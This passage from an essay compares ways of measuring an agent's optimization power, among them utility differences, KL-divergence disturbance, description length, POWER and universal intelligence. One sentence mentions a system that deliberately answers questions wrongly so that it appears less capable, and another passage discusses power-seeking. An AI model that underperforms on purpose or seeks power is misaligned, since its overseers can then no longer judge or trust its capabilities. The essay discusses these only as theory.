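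The theorem is that a measure meets all six conditions exactly when it has the form

score = k × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p)

where k is a positive number that can depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the result. The proof is short.

1. By linearity, the score of any q is the average of the scores of single outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under q. So each outcome x has a score of its own, f(x).
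2. By strict monotonicity, ranking gambles by their average f gives the same order as ranking them by their average u. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that two sets of numbers which rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and their zero. So f(x) = k × u(x) + c, with k positive.
3. By the zero condition, the average of f under the baseline is 0. This fixes c at −k times the baseline expected utility, which gives the formula.
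4. Adding a constant to every utility now makes no difference. For scaling to make no difference, k has to fall to a tenth when the utilities grow tenfold. Continuity requires k to vary smoothly.

In the other direction, anyone can check that a formula of this kind meets the conditions.

Only the choice of unit remains free. The sequel's example was the difference in utility between two outcomes picked in advance, but the unit could also be the baseline standard deviation or the largest possible gain. The sequel allowed that some subtler k might be interesting, but took the theorem as fairly strong evidence that nothing meeting the six conditions would satisfy the seventh.

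One reader questioned the conditions. Someone who wants to maximize income can take a menial job, or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The reader asked why we should assume that the robbery takes less optimization power. The reply conceded that a measure could reasonably track how difficult a result is to achieve instead of how desirable it is. The case for measuring desirability is that people may want to give credit only for useful optimization, and a robbery that brings in little money isn't very useful to the robber.

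### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician known for work on the theory of agents, suggested giving up linearity. He starts from "disturbance", which measures how much an action changes the world, regardless of anyone's goals. He then defines the optimization power of a result as the least disturbance that would achieve something at least as good. Any disturbance the system caused beyond that minimum was unnecessary.

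The sequel measured disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x)/p(x))

Making X6 certain, when it had a probability of 1/8, is a disturbance of 3 bits. The smallest disturbance that achieves an expected utility of 6 is 1.01 bits, which leaves every outcome possible but shifts probability towards outcomes with higher utility. A system that reaches X6 therefore scores 1.01 bits, and the other 1.99 bits count as waste.

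AI researchers use the same divergence, without Garrabrant's minimum, to measure how much training has changed a language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found clean trends as the divergence grew within a single training method, but advised against using the divergence to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without increasing its reward, while small, well-aimed changes can greatly alter its behaviour. Taking the minimum excludes the divergence that adds no reward.

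The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The published formula for gains puts the baseline first. Reaching X7 for certain then scores infinity, because the baseline gives a probability of 1/8 to outcomes that the result rules out. In the reverse order, used in the figures above, X7 scores 3 bits. The order matters less for lower outcomes. X6, for example, scores 1.07 bits as published and 1.01 reversed.

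| Result | Ranking score (bits) | Gain in standard deviations | Least disturbance, reversed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 3 | 1.53 | 3 |
| X6 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| X4 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

A system that reaches X4 gains very little, because X4 is worth 4 and the baseline average is 3.5. The system looks a third of the way to X7 only by the ranking score.

The published measure scores a loss as minus the least disturbance needed to get from the bad result back to something as good as the baseline. The published order gives a finite score here. A system that is certain to end up in X0 scores −1 bit, because an even chance of X0 and X7 would restore the average of 3.5. Reversing the order would make this score infinite, so anyone who wants finite scores at both extremes should reverse the formula only for gains.

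The sequel proves that Garrabrant's measure meets the first five conditions. But the measure loses linearity, so the scores of single outcomes can no longer be averaged to score a gamble. In the reversed order, a coin flip between X7 and leaving the world alone scores 0.45 bits, far below 1.5, the average of the two outcomes' scores of 3 and 0. This is acceptable for someone who scores whole policies, but someone who records results one at a time and averages them will get the wrong answer.

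### Testing the objection

The 2012 objection was that a measure shouldn't rate an effective agent as weak just because it wants little. The table gives the highest score each of four agents could get for any result if the measurer divides the agent's gain by the baseline standard deviation.

| Agent | Baseline average | Standard deviation | Largest gain | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with any of X4 to X7 (utility 1, otherwise 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
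| Wants exactly X7 (utility 1, otherwise 0) | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Values X0 to X7 at 0 to 7 | 3.5 | 2.29 | 3.5 | 1.53 |
| Indifferent to everything | any constant | 0 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

The contented agent's highest possible score is still low, and giving it finer preferences among the outcomes it dislikes doesn't raise it. If it values X0 to X3 at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and everything from X4 up at 4, its highest score falls to 0.85. By Cantelli's inequality, no score can exceed √(1/P(top class) − 1), whatever the other utilities are. This limit is 1 when the top class has a baseline probability of 1/2, and 2.65 when that probability is 1/8.

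The new measure reverses part of the original complaint. For reaching X7, the agent with eight levels of preference scores 1.53 and the agent with one exact wish scores 2.65, although their ranking scores are equal. The gap is far larger for the ten-digit printer. An agent that values each number N at −N scores 1.73 for printing 0, while one that wants 0 and regards every other number as an equal failure scores about 100,000.

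Garrabrant's measure also limits the contented agent to a low score. In the reversed order, the least disturbance that guarantees a best outcome is −log₂ P(top class), which is also the upper limit on Yudkowsky's score. The contented agent gets at most 1 bit, and the agents that want X7 most get at most 3. The indifferent agent scores 0 because it likes every outcome equally and so doesn't need to change anything.

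No choice of unit gives an indifferent agent a score that satisfies all six conditions. If an agent's result scores above zero, repeatedly halving the agent's utilities leaves the score unchanged, because scaling makes no difference, but brings the utilities closer to those of an indifferent agent. Continuity then requires the indifferent agent to have the same positive score, while the zero condition requires it to score 0. The measurer must exclude indifferent agents to avoid this contradiction, so the theorem applies only to agents that prefer some results to others.

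The objection still applies to the sequel's framework. Of the two contented agents that move from X3 to X4, one is capable of far more, but the framework uses only the baseline, the result and the utility function, which are the same for both. No formula built from these inputs can give the more capable agent a higher score for its unused abilities.

Mennen's version does use the agent's options, but unhelpfully. Suppose a contented agent can either stay at X3, which is worth 0, or move to X4, which is worth 1. Moving scores 1. If the agent can also move to X5, X6 or X7, four of its five options are worth 1, so the average rises to 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.4, and moving to X4 scores only 0.5. The score halves even though the agent has three more options, because a random choice would now probably succeed.

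Dividing by the largest possible gain means a contented agent is no longer limited to a low score, but it does so by giving a score of 1 to every agent that gets what it wants. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that any utility-based score could support comparisons between goals. The commenter asked whether two identical agents, one given an easy task and the other an impossible one, should score the same because they are identical, or whether the one that succeeds should score higher. The commenter proposed comparing only agents with the same utility function. The reply was that the easy task probably should earn the higher score, and that a measure can still be useful when comparisons between different goals are unfair.

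That restriction makes the scores safer to use, but they still don't show what a contented agent could do. In the exchange about the robbery, the defender of desirability added that the utility someone achieves can be a rough sign of how wide a range of options they had. This is reasonable for an agent that always wants more, since a wider range usually contains something better. But an agent that X4 already satisfies completely gains no utility from access to X5, X6 and X7.

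## Converting between rankings and utilities

The 2012 commenter who distinguished preference-centric from utility-centric measures thought that one could convert rankings to utilities and vice versa. Converting utilities to a ranking is easy but loses information. Converting a ranking to utilities requires extra information. For a score in bits, that information comes from the baseline, which describes the world without the agent and doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

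### From utilities to a ranking

You can turn a utility function into a ranking by sorting the outcomes by utility and discarding the numbers. Changing the utilities without changing their order doesn't affect Yudkowsky's score. Suppose the eight outcomes have utilities of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, instead of 0 to 7. X6 still scores 2 bits, but the system now makes different choices. With utilities of 0 to 7, it prefers X6, worth 6, to a coin flip between X4 and X7, worth 5.5. With the doubling utilities, it prefers the coin flip, worth 72, to X6, worth 64.

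A ranking still settles some choices between gambles. A coin flip between X5 and X7 is better than one between X4 and X6 whatever the utilities are, because both possible outcomes are better. Most choices also depend on the utilities. The 2024 critique of ranking-based measures that used a container of gas as an example compares two agents. One reaches the best outcome half the time and the third-best half the time. The other reaches the second-best outcome 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. With utilities of 0 to 7, the first agent is barely ahead in expected utility, 6 to 5.98. If X7 is worth 6.5 instead of 7, the ranking stays the same, but the first agent drops to 5.75 and falls behind.

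### From a ranking to utilities

Infinitely many utility functions fit any ranking that has at least three levels. A baseline helps the measurer pick one by showing how rare each result is, but they still have to decide how to turn rarity into a number. Here are three ways to do that for the eight equally likely outcomes.

| Number given to each outcome | X4 | X6 | X7 | X4 or X7 at even odds | Better prospect |
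|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes it beats | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.69 | X6 |
| Score in bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Neither |
| Average number of random tries needed to do as well | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | The gamble |

The logarithm is useful for adding up the scores of independent tasks, but that has no bearing on how much risk a system should accept.

Averaging scores in bits treats them as utilities. The scores for X0 to X7 are 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3, and a system that maximizes its expected score behaves exactly like an agent with those utilities. Such an agent favors risky bets on the best outcomes because the steps between scores grow towards the top, from 0.19 between X0 and X1 to 1 between X6 and X7. It would give up a certain X4 for a gamble between X7 and X0 if the chance of X7 were better than 1 in 3. An agent with evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 7 would need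 a chance better than 4 in 7. The effect is stronger with more outcomes. The bits agent would give up a certain 10-bit result, which is better than all but about one in a thousand outcomes, for a slightly better than even chance of a 20-bit result, even if losing the gamble meant the worst possible outcome.

The bits agent values Armstrong's gamble, X4 or X7 at even odds, as much as X6. The system he described prefers X6 at first, switches to the gamble when he raises the utility of X7 to around ten trillion, and returns to X6 when he raises its utility to around ten trillion too. The bits agent stays indifferent throughout, because neither the ranking nor the baseline has changed. Averaging the scores is therefore correct for a system whose utilities match the bits, but can be badly wrong for other systems.

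The scores fail in the same way in the 2023 counterexample, which has three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. By the system's own utilities, the middle outcome is three quarters of the way from worst to best, but by the scores it is only 37% of the way (0.58 bits out of 1.58). Because 37% is less than half, the scores make a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes look better than the middle outcome.

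These borrowed utilities also depend on the baseline, which is what would happen without the system. Suppose that at baseline X7 happens half the time and the other seven outcomes share the remaining probability equally. X4, X6 and X7 now score 0.49, 0.81 and 1 bits. The gamble averages 0.74 bits, so the bits agent now prefers X6, even though the system's goals haven't changed.

### When the ranking includes gambles

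A ranking contains far more information if it covers gambles as well as sure outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that such a ranking fixes the utilities, apart from their unit and zero, if it meets certain conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles consistently. No outcome can be so terrible that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. And if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, sets out a well-known defence of such conditions, which is that people who violate them are disposed to make a series of choices that is sure to leave them worse off than they could have been.

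A measurer can find an agent's utilities by setting X0 at 0 and X7 at 1, then offering the agent choices between a gamble on those two outcomes and a certain outcome in between. The certain outcome's utility is the chance of X7 (with X0 otherwise) at which the agent likes both options equally. An agent with evenly spaced utilities puts X4 at 4/7 and X6 at 6/7, while the bits agent puts them at 1/3 and 2/3. The two agents rank the eight outcomes identically, but the measurer could tell them apart with a few of these choices. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary because the measurer chose the utilities of X0 and X7.

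So the 2012 commenter was right about translating in both directions if "preferences" includes preferences between gambles. That translation needs no baseline. If the measurer knows only how the system ranks sure outcomes, she has to get the sizes of the utility differences from somewhere else.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests a way to judge plans that combines the two approaches. It uses utilities to rank the plans, then scores each plan by its place in the ranking. The observer must also know how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome, perhaps from watching it carried out many times. Suppose a system has four plans, all equally likely by default. This table shows each plan's score in bits under Armstrong's three sets of utilities.

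| Utilities of X0 to X7 | X6 for certain | X4 or X7 at even odds | X0 or X7 at even odds | X3 for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |
| The same, but X7 is worth ten trillion | 0.42 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X7 is worth ten trillion and X6 one less | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |

The best plan now always gets the highest score, which averaging the scores of outcomes couldn't guarantee. But the information about size is still lost one step later. The first and last rows are the same, even though the best plan beats the next by half a unit in one and about five trillion in the other.

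The scores also depend on which plans the measurer counts. Armstrong considered counting every mixture of the eight outcomes, with all mixtures equally likely. With utilities of 0 to 7, only one mixture in 5,040 is worth at least as much as X6, so X6 scores 12.3 bits instead of 2, and the gamble between X4 and X7 scores 8.2 bits. X7 scores infinity because no other mixture matches it.

Armstrong still wanted a rule that would let him average scores, but X7's infinite score prevented this. A gamble that gives X7 with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and otherwise X0 would have an infinite average score, although nearly every other mixture is better. One commenter replied that nobody is ever certain of X7 in practice, and that mixtures should be ranked by their expected utility, not by averaging scores. The gamble then scores almost nothing. Armstrong also disliked listing mixtures as outcomes, since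 to a Bayesian a mixture only expresses uncertainty about which outcome will happen. Another commenter avoided this by starting from the system's possible outputs, since a system can't print a mixture of two answers, even if it doesn't know what either will lead to. This gives the measurer a definite list of options, which needn't include every mixture.

### Utility as description length

Another way to convert a utility function into bits preserves the sizes of differences in utility. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth (johnswentworth) described optimizing as making the world easier to describe in a particular code. Efficient codes give common things short descriptions. In Morse code, for example, "e" is a single dot, while "q" takes four symbols. If a model gives an outcome probability P, the best code for that model describes the outcome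 in −log₂ P bits.

Wentworth uses a model of the world as the agent would like it to be, rather than the usual best guess about how the world is. For a builder, that might be a model in which there is probably a house on the site. A finished house then takes a shorter description than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the site.

Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes can be turned into such a model. Give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, after multiplying the utility by some positive number α. (Wentworth uses e instead of 2, which changes only the unit.) The length of the description is then

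length(x) = C − α × u(x)

where C is the same for every outcome. Expected length falls exactly as expected utility rises, so minimizing one means maximizing the other. It works in reverse too, because the logarithm of a model's probabilities is a utility function.

With utilities of 0 to 7 and α equal to 1, X7 takes 0.99 bits to describe, X6 takes 1.99 and X4 takes 3.99. Armstrong's gamble takes 2.49 bits on average, half a bit more than X6, which matches the difference between their utilities of 5.5 and 6. If the measurer raises X7's utility to ten trillion, the gamble takes about five trillion fewer bits than X6.

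However, α can be any positive number, as Wentworth himself points out in his post. If it is 10, the agent makes the same choices, but X6 leads by 5 bits. Moving from the baseline average to X6 saves 2.5 bits with one value of α and 25 with the other. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that this is just expected utility with a constant added, so it gives no independent unit.

A system's behaviour might fix the scale α. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems don't always take the best option, but only tend to take better options more often. The scale would then show how large a difference in utility has to be to affect the system's choices. Someone asked in reply where such a number would come from. One could estimate it from the system's choices. For example, if the system picks one option exactly twice as often as another worth one unit less,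 α is 1. But this measures how consistently the system chooses, and a system could be perfectly consistent while having only poor options.

The absolute number of bits also means little in Wentworth's treatment of unlimited utilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, asked how the method could handle an agent that always wants more paperclips. Such an agent's utility has no upper limit, but no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth proposed taking a limit in which every outcome needs infinitely many bits, and tracking only the differences between outcomes. Each extra paperclip then saves α bits, even though no outcome has a finite total.

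In the exchange most relevant to the 2012 objection, a commenter imagined a world described by 100 bits and an agent that dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of its possible states and is equally happy with the rest. Specifying one of the states the agent likes takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying it shortens the description by only 0.42 bits, however strongly it prefers those states. The commenter thought this counted against the idea that optimizing is compression.

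Wentworth called it "a feature, not a bug". The agent has a very large target to hit, and other agents can probably satisfy it without giving up much, which matters when they make deals with it. He added that changes in utility are large or small only relative to other changes in the same utility function, whereas compression gives an absolute sense of size.

That last claim doesn't fit well with a free α. The 0.42 bits comes from treating the disliked states as impossible, which happens in the limit as α grows. In that limit, the strength of the preference no longer affects the score, which becomes −log₂(3/4), Yudkowsky's score for reaching the top class. Wentworth gets an absolute unit here only by going back to a ranking. His point about deals still holds. A low score for a contented agent is useful for estimating what it would take to keep the agent happy, but not for estimating what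 the agent could do.

The commenter also described a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another wants them in the left column, and a third wants them in the top row. If the rocks are identical and all arrangements are equally likely, fulfilling each wish counts as 44 bits of optimization, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth answered that energy matters because people could use it for other things, so the measurer should include the rest of the world in the description. This is reasonable, but it means that scoring the wall requires considering everything else people could have done with the energy.

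### Does optimization need more than an ordering?

Alex Altair avoids these difficulties by treating optimization as movement up an ordering and leaving utilities to agents. In a comment under *Draft introduction to optimization*, he explains that a theory using only orderings can rank one state as worse than another but has no measure of how bad a state is. Making X0 a thousand times worse therefore changes nothing, and an endless series of ever-worse states causes no problem because their total probability can't exceed 1. He dislikes calling the ordering a preference ordering, since that suggests an agent with the preference in its mind. Dovetail, a research group that studies agents and optimization, uses similar definitions, under which a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system but not an agent.

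Several readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that utilities separate agents from other optimizers. One pointed out that an agent facing two gambles only has to act, and could do so without deciding which gamble is better, for instance by blending the two and picking at random. Another thought that having a utility function doesn't distinguish any system from others, because one can be found for every system.

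*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) makes the same point with a rock, which maximizes utility perfectly if it most wants to sit there. The post attributes this to the lack of an obvious scale, such as money or food. The rock's behavior can't be tested the way a person's spending can. Someone who pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange, and then $1 to swap it back, is irrational, has no utility function over fruit, or doesn't mind losing money.

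A third reader argued that even for a ball, it might make sense to use more than a ranking of outcomes. If the ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as something like utilities. The reader admitted that it would be circular to derive the utilities from what the ball usually does and then score the ball against them. Altair replied that he had never needed such utilities, and that he had been working only with deterministic systems, where each starting point leads to a single path and frequencies have no meaning.

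He is right about deterministic systems judged by their final state, because the measurer has only two states to compare and the ordering ranks them. The 2024 critique is about other cases. Most real environments are uncertain, at least to anyone observing them, so the measurer faces choices like the one between the two agents earlier in this section, which an ordering can't settle.

Time causes similar trouble even without uncertainty. Suppose one system stays at X4 for three days, while another starts at X4, drops to X1 and finishes at X7. Altair's *Draft* calls the second pattern investment and suggests it may be a sign of an agent, which can accept worse states now to reach better ones later.

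| Basis for comparison | X4, X4, X4 | X4, X1, X7 | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | X4 | X7 | Investor |
| Worst state | X4 | X1 | Steady |
| Median state | X4 | X4 | Tie |
| Sum of utilities of 0 to 7 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Sum of the square roots of those utilities | 6 | 5.65 | Steady |
| Sum of scores in bits | 3 | 4.19 | Investor |

The first three comparisons use only the ranking, and the last three use numbers that all fit the same ranking. The results conflict within each group. The critique also discusses counting a system as an optimizer only if no state is worse than the one before, but that rule would exclude every investor.

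It then tried giving each state its score in bits and adding up the scores over time, perhaps with less weight on later ones. This works, but it turns the problem into maximizing a sum of rewards, which the ordinal approach was meant to avoid. Altair's draft has another measure, counterfactual optimization, which takes a system's rise in score and subtracts the average rise from a range of starting points. According to the critique, this measure still ranks agents by their expected bits if they start from the same state and are measured at the same moment, because it subtracts the same amount from each. This brings back the agent that favors long shots, which again rates Armstrong's gamble as highly as X6.

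The critique concluded that this casts doubt on the usefulness of the ordinal approach. That conclusion seems too strong for Altair's main aim, which was to recognize optimization in things like craters and evolution. But it is fair for anyone who wants to compare agents, because they will end up using numerical values, and it is better to choose those deliberately than to inherit them from a baseline.

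She could also rank whole histories instead of single states. The *Bridging* post assigns utilities to entire trajectories, in simple cases by adding up the utility of each moment. The critique, crediting Altair, suggests looking for conditions under which an ordering of states would order most histories without any numbers. This is easy when one history is at least as good as another at every moment, but the steady system and the investor don't fit that case. Ranking histories directly also brings back the problem of choosing the preferences after seeing the result. For example, an observer could credit a rock that sat still all afternoon with achieving the best possible afternoon. Altair acknowledges this problem under his introduction and tries to address it in a separate draft.

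## Scoring a system over many possible goals

A measurer can credit a satisfied agent with abilities it isn't using by scoring it on goals it might have had as well as the one it has. This works only if she lets the agent's behaviour change with the goal.

### Averaging over rankings

Suppose she keeps the behaviour fixed and varies the ranking. She watches a system reach X4, then scores that result against all 40,320 possible rankings of the eight outcomes without ties. X4 holds each position, from best to worst, in 5,040 of them, so its average score is 1.09 bits, the same as the average for an unsteered outcome under a single ranking. Every other outcome has the same average, so all systems tie, including a rock and a system that always reaches X7.

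In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved more general results of this kind, which they called the "no free lunch" theorems. If every possible objective counts equally, all search algorithms do equally well on average after checking the same number of different candidates. In the eight-outcome example, a searcher that checks three outcomes and keeps the best averages 2.06 bits, whichever three it checks. Using earlier results to choose what to check next doesn't help, because when all rankings count equally, those results give no information about where the better remaining outcomes are.

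The method that works is to score what the system would do if it had each possible goal. This assumes that a system could have a different goal and the same abilities, which may not be true of every system. Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, and a system can bring about any of four of them and always chooses the one its goal ranks highest. Those four outcomes can occupy the eight places in the ranking in 70 ways, all equally common across the possible rankings.

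| Place of the best outcome it can reach | Ways, out of 70 | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35 | 3 |
| 2nd | 20 | 2 |
| 3rd | 10 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4 | 1 |
| 5th | 1 | 0.68 |

The average is (35×3 + 20×2 + 10×1.42 + 4×1 + 1×0.68) / 70, or 2.34 bits. The same calculation for other systems gives the middle column below. The last column gives the averages when the list of outcomes is very long and the system can still reach only a few of them.

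| Outcomes the system can reach | Average with eight outcomes | Average with very many outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 2.34 | 3.01 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.92 |

Averaging over many possible goals separates the two agents that move from X3 to X4. The agent that can bring about any of the eight outcomes averages 3.00 bits, while the one that can only stay at X3 or move to X4 averages 1.68. Both agents are content with anything from X4 up, but their scores don't depend on that preference, which is what the 2012 commenter asked for.

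It also partly answers Tyler's complaint about the size of the search space. A printer that can print only one number averages about 1.44 bits whether the measurer lists ten-digit or twenty-digit numbers. An agent that can print any number still scores 33 bits with ten digits and 66 with twenty, but the difference is now justified because the agent can bring about more outcomes with twenty digits.

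### Average reward, and how skill comes in

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) averages over reward functions instead of rankings, and treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and physical restraint reduces a person's power because it hinders most of them.

An agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. In the simplest case, the agent makes one choice among k states, and the measurer draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The highest of k such draws averages k/(k + 1). An agent with one option therefore gets 0.5 on average, and agents with two, four and eight options get 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89.

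For an agent that goes on acting, they define

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R is a reward function. V\*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the total into a kind of average per step. Without it, the total would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

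An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. If it can either stay or move permanently to a second state, its POWER is 2/3. Both numbers match the one-choice values. If it can visit the second state only on every other step, its POWER is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

All of these figures assume that the agent finds the best course of action for every goal. POWER in this form therefore depends on the agent's position and not on its skill, so an incompetent king has as much of it as a brilliant one would on the same throne. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem using the example of a lottery. Some course of action would lead a person to buy the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win.

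In an appendix, the paper scores the agent on the course of action it would actually come up with for each reward function, instead of the best one. The example has five possible final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among 10^(10¹⁰). At first the agent knows nothing and acts at random whatever its goal, so with rewards drawn evenly from 0 to 1, its average reward is 0.5. The average rises to 0.75 once it has learned the routes to the three easy states, and to 0.83 if it ever learns all five routes.

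The 0.5 is another instance of the fixed-behaviour tie, because an agent that ignores its goal gets an average reward however many options it has.

The 2012 comment left open whether an effective agent is one that has a lot to work with or one that makes good use of what it has. A measurer with both versions of POWER can report the two separately. The agent that knows three routes gets 0.75 out of a possible 0.83, and it misses the other 0.08 because of what it doesn't know. The skill-adjusted figure is harder to obtain because the measurer has to know what the agent would do with goals it has never had.

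### Letting the agent discover the goal

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) avoids that difficulty by having the agent learn the goal from the rewards it receives as it acts, so nobody has to explain it. The paper defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a player who notices a bias should change the guess.

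The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

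Infinitely many environments qualify, so the weights can't all be equal. Equal weights would be a poor choice even for a finite list. If every possible pattern of rewards counted the same, past rewards wouldn't help predict future ones, so learning wouldn't improve an agent's score and the agents would tie again. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They wanted agents that reason this way to do well on average, even if it sometimes leads them to the wrong answer.

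They illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. After twelve rounds any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth. A dim player who has missed the pattern might survive. The formula still gives the sensible player a higher score, because the same game without the gun has a shorter program and so gets more weight. Scoring over many games deals with Cyan's point about lottery tickets better than scoring a single result can.

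The weights depend on how complicated an environment is to describe, not on how hard it is to do well in. A very complicated environment could give the full reward to every agent, including those that do nothing.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is superb at chess but useless in nearly all of the infinitely many other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, usually repeats the best one, and acts at random a tenth of the time. They add that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it.

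The formula works for an agent that learns from rewards, because such an agent behaves differently when the rewards are different. This distinguishes it from the averaging that fails, which also leaves the agent unchanged. The formula is much less informative about an agent that ignores rewards. The coin-guarding AI system can engineer a star, but it would keep guarding its coin whatever the environment rewarded, so it would probably score below the basic learner.

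Legg and Hutter considered agents of roughly this kind. They thought that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That reasoning doesn't settle the 2012 objection. Somebody may later give a more demanding goal to a system that now has an undemanding one, and anyone who could make that change, or worries about it, has a practical reason to know what would happen.

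Jessica Taylor (2025), in *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, objects that universal intelligence scores every agent by reward, so it doesn't measure how good an agent is at anything else. She compares this to calling a paperclip maximizer stupid because it makes so few staples. Her rough alternative is to measure intelligence by how much an agent tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. For example, paperclip and staple maximizers would both want the energy of stars.

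Taylor's proposal gives the coin-guarding system a high score because the system builds a Dyson sphere, but it builds one only because it pursues its small goal without limit. Someone equally capable who is happy to watch television at home gathers no energy and scores low. Taylor recognizes the problem in more extreme cases, such as a very impatient agent or one that wants to die as fast as possible, neither of which would build up resources. So the score still depends on what the agent wants, though not on whether it wants paperclips or staples.

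A reader also pointed out that accumulating resources makes sense only over several turns, whereas an agent can show intelligence in a single turn. Taylor replied that the cases she cares about, such as inventing new technology, take many turns. She acknowledged that a system that deliberately answers a question wrongly might need a different measure, because it would appear unintelligent on a test of accuracy.

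### Comparing goals by their spread

An average can hide large differences in how well a system achieves different goals. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed looking at these differences directly. He was thinking of an AI system that serves a company's chief executive faithfully but is much better at making the company money than at improving the world. The executive wants both, and might give the system a lot of influence without realizing that it will do much less for the second goal.

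Hubinger starts by scoring a whole system on a single goal. He compares it with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of available actions, ranked by utility. The system's optimization power is −log₂ q for the quantilizer that matches it. Hubinger asks for the smallest q that does at least as well as the system, but smaller fractions generally do better, so he must mean the largest. Suppose the actions are the eight outcomes with utilities of 0 to 7, and the system always chooses X6. A random pick from X5, X6 and X7 also has an average utility of 6, so q is 3/8 and the system scores 1.42 bits, compared with 2 bits under Yudkowsky's formula.

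He then supposes that a training method can produce a system for any goal in some set. He scores each system on its own goal and takes the standard deviation of the scores. A small standard deviation means the method works about equally well for all the goals.

The standard deviation of a system's scores across goals is useful, but it doesn't measure power. It is 0 for a method that scores 20 bits on every goal, and also for one that scores 0 bits on every goal. In the eight-outcome example, averaged over strict rankings, it falls from 0.95 bits for a system that can reach one outcome to 0.72 for one that can reach four and 0 for one that can reach all eight. It falls with reach in this example only because the system with full reach gets the maximum score on every goal. A report that gives the standard deviation should therefore give the average too.

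Easily satisfied goals cause trouble here as well, because an action can look much more optimized than it is when many actions tie for best. Hubinger would rule such goals out by requiring that a quantilizer always do strictly better when it picks from a smaller top fraction of actions. If an agent's own goal is easily satisfied, this rule excludes it from the comparison, and the measurer tests the training method on the more demanding goals that remain.

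Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested subtracting the length of each goal's description from the score for that goal. Hubinger's baseline gives more weight to policies (complete rules for how to act) that have short programs, so policies with long programs score higher. But a program for pursuing a goal often has to state the goal, which makes the program longer. Suppose the skilled part of a program takes 2,000 bits whatever the goal, and two goals take 100 and 500 bits to state. The policies then score about 2,100 and 2,500 bits, with a standard deviation of 200, although the method is equally good at both goals. After the subtraction, both score about 2,000.

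### Choosing one goal and charging for it

Kosoy made the same subtraction in her own measure, goal-directed intelligence. It doesn't average over goals. It looks for the one goal that best accounts for what the system does. For a given policy, a measurer considers possible goals and possible beliefs about the world, and calculates

g = (length of the shortest program that does at least as well) − (length of the goal) − (cost of the beliefs)

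The penalty for the beliefs, measured in bits, grows as they depart from a standard prior that gives simpler worlds higher probability. The system's score is the largest g that any combination of goal and beliefs gives. Kosoy also has a version that penalizes computing time and memory.

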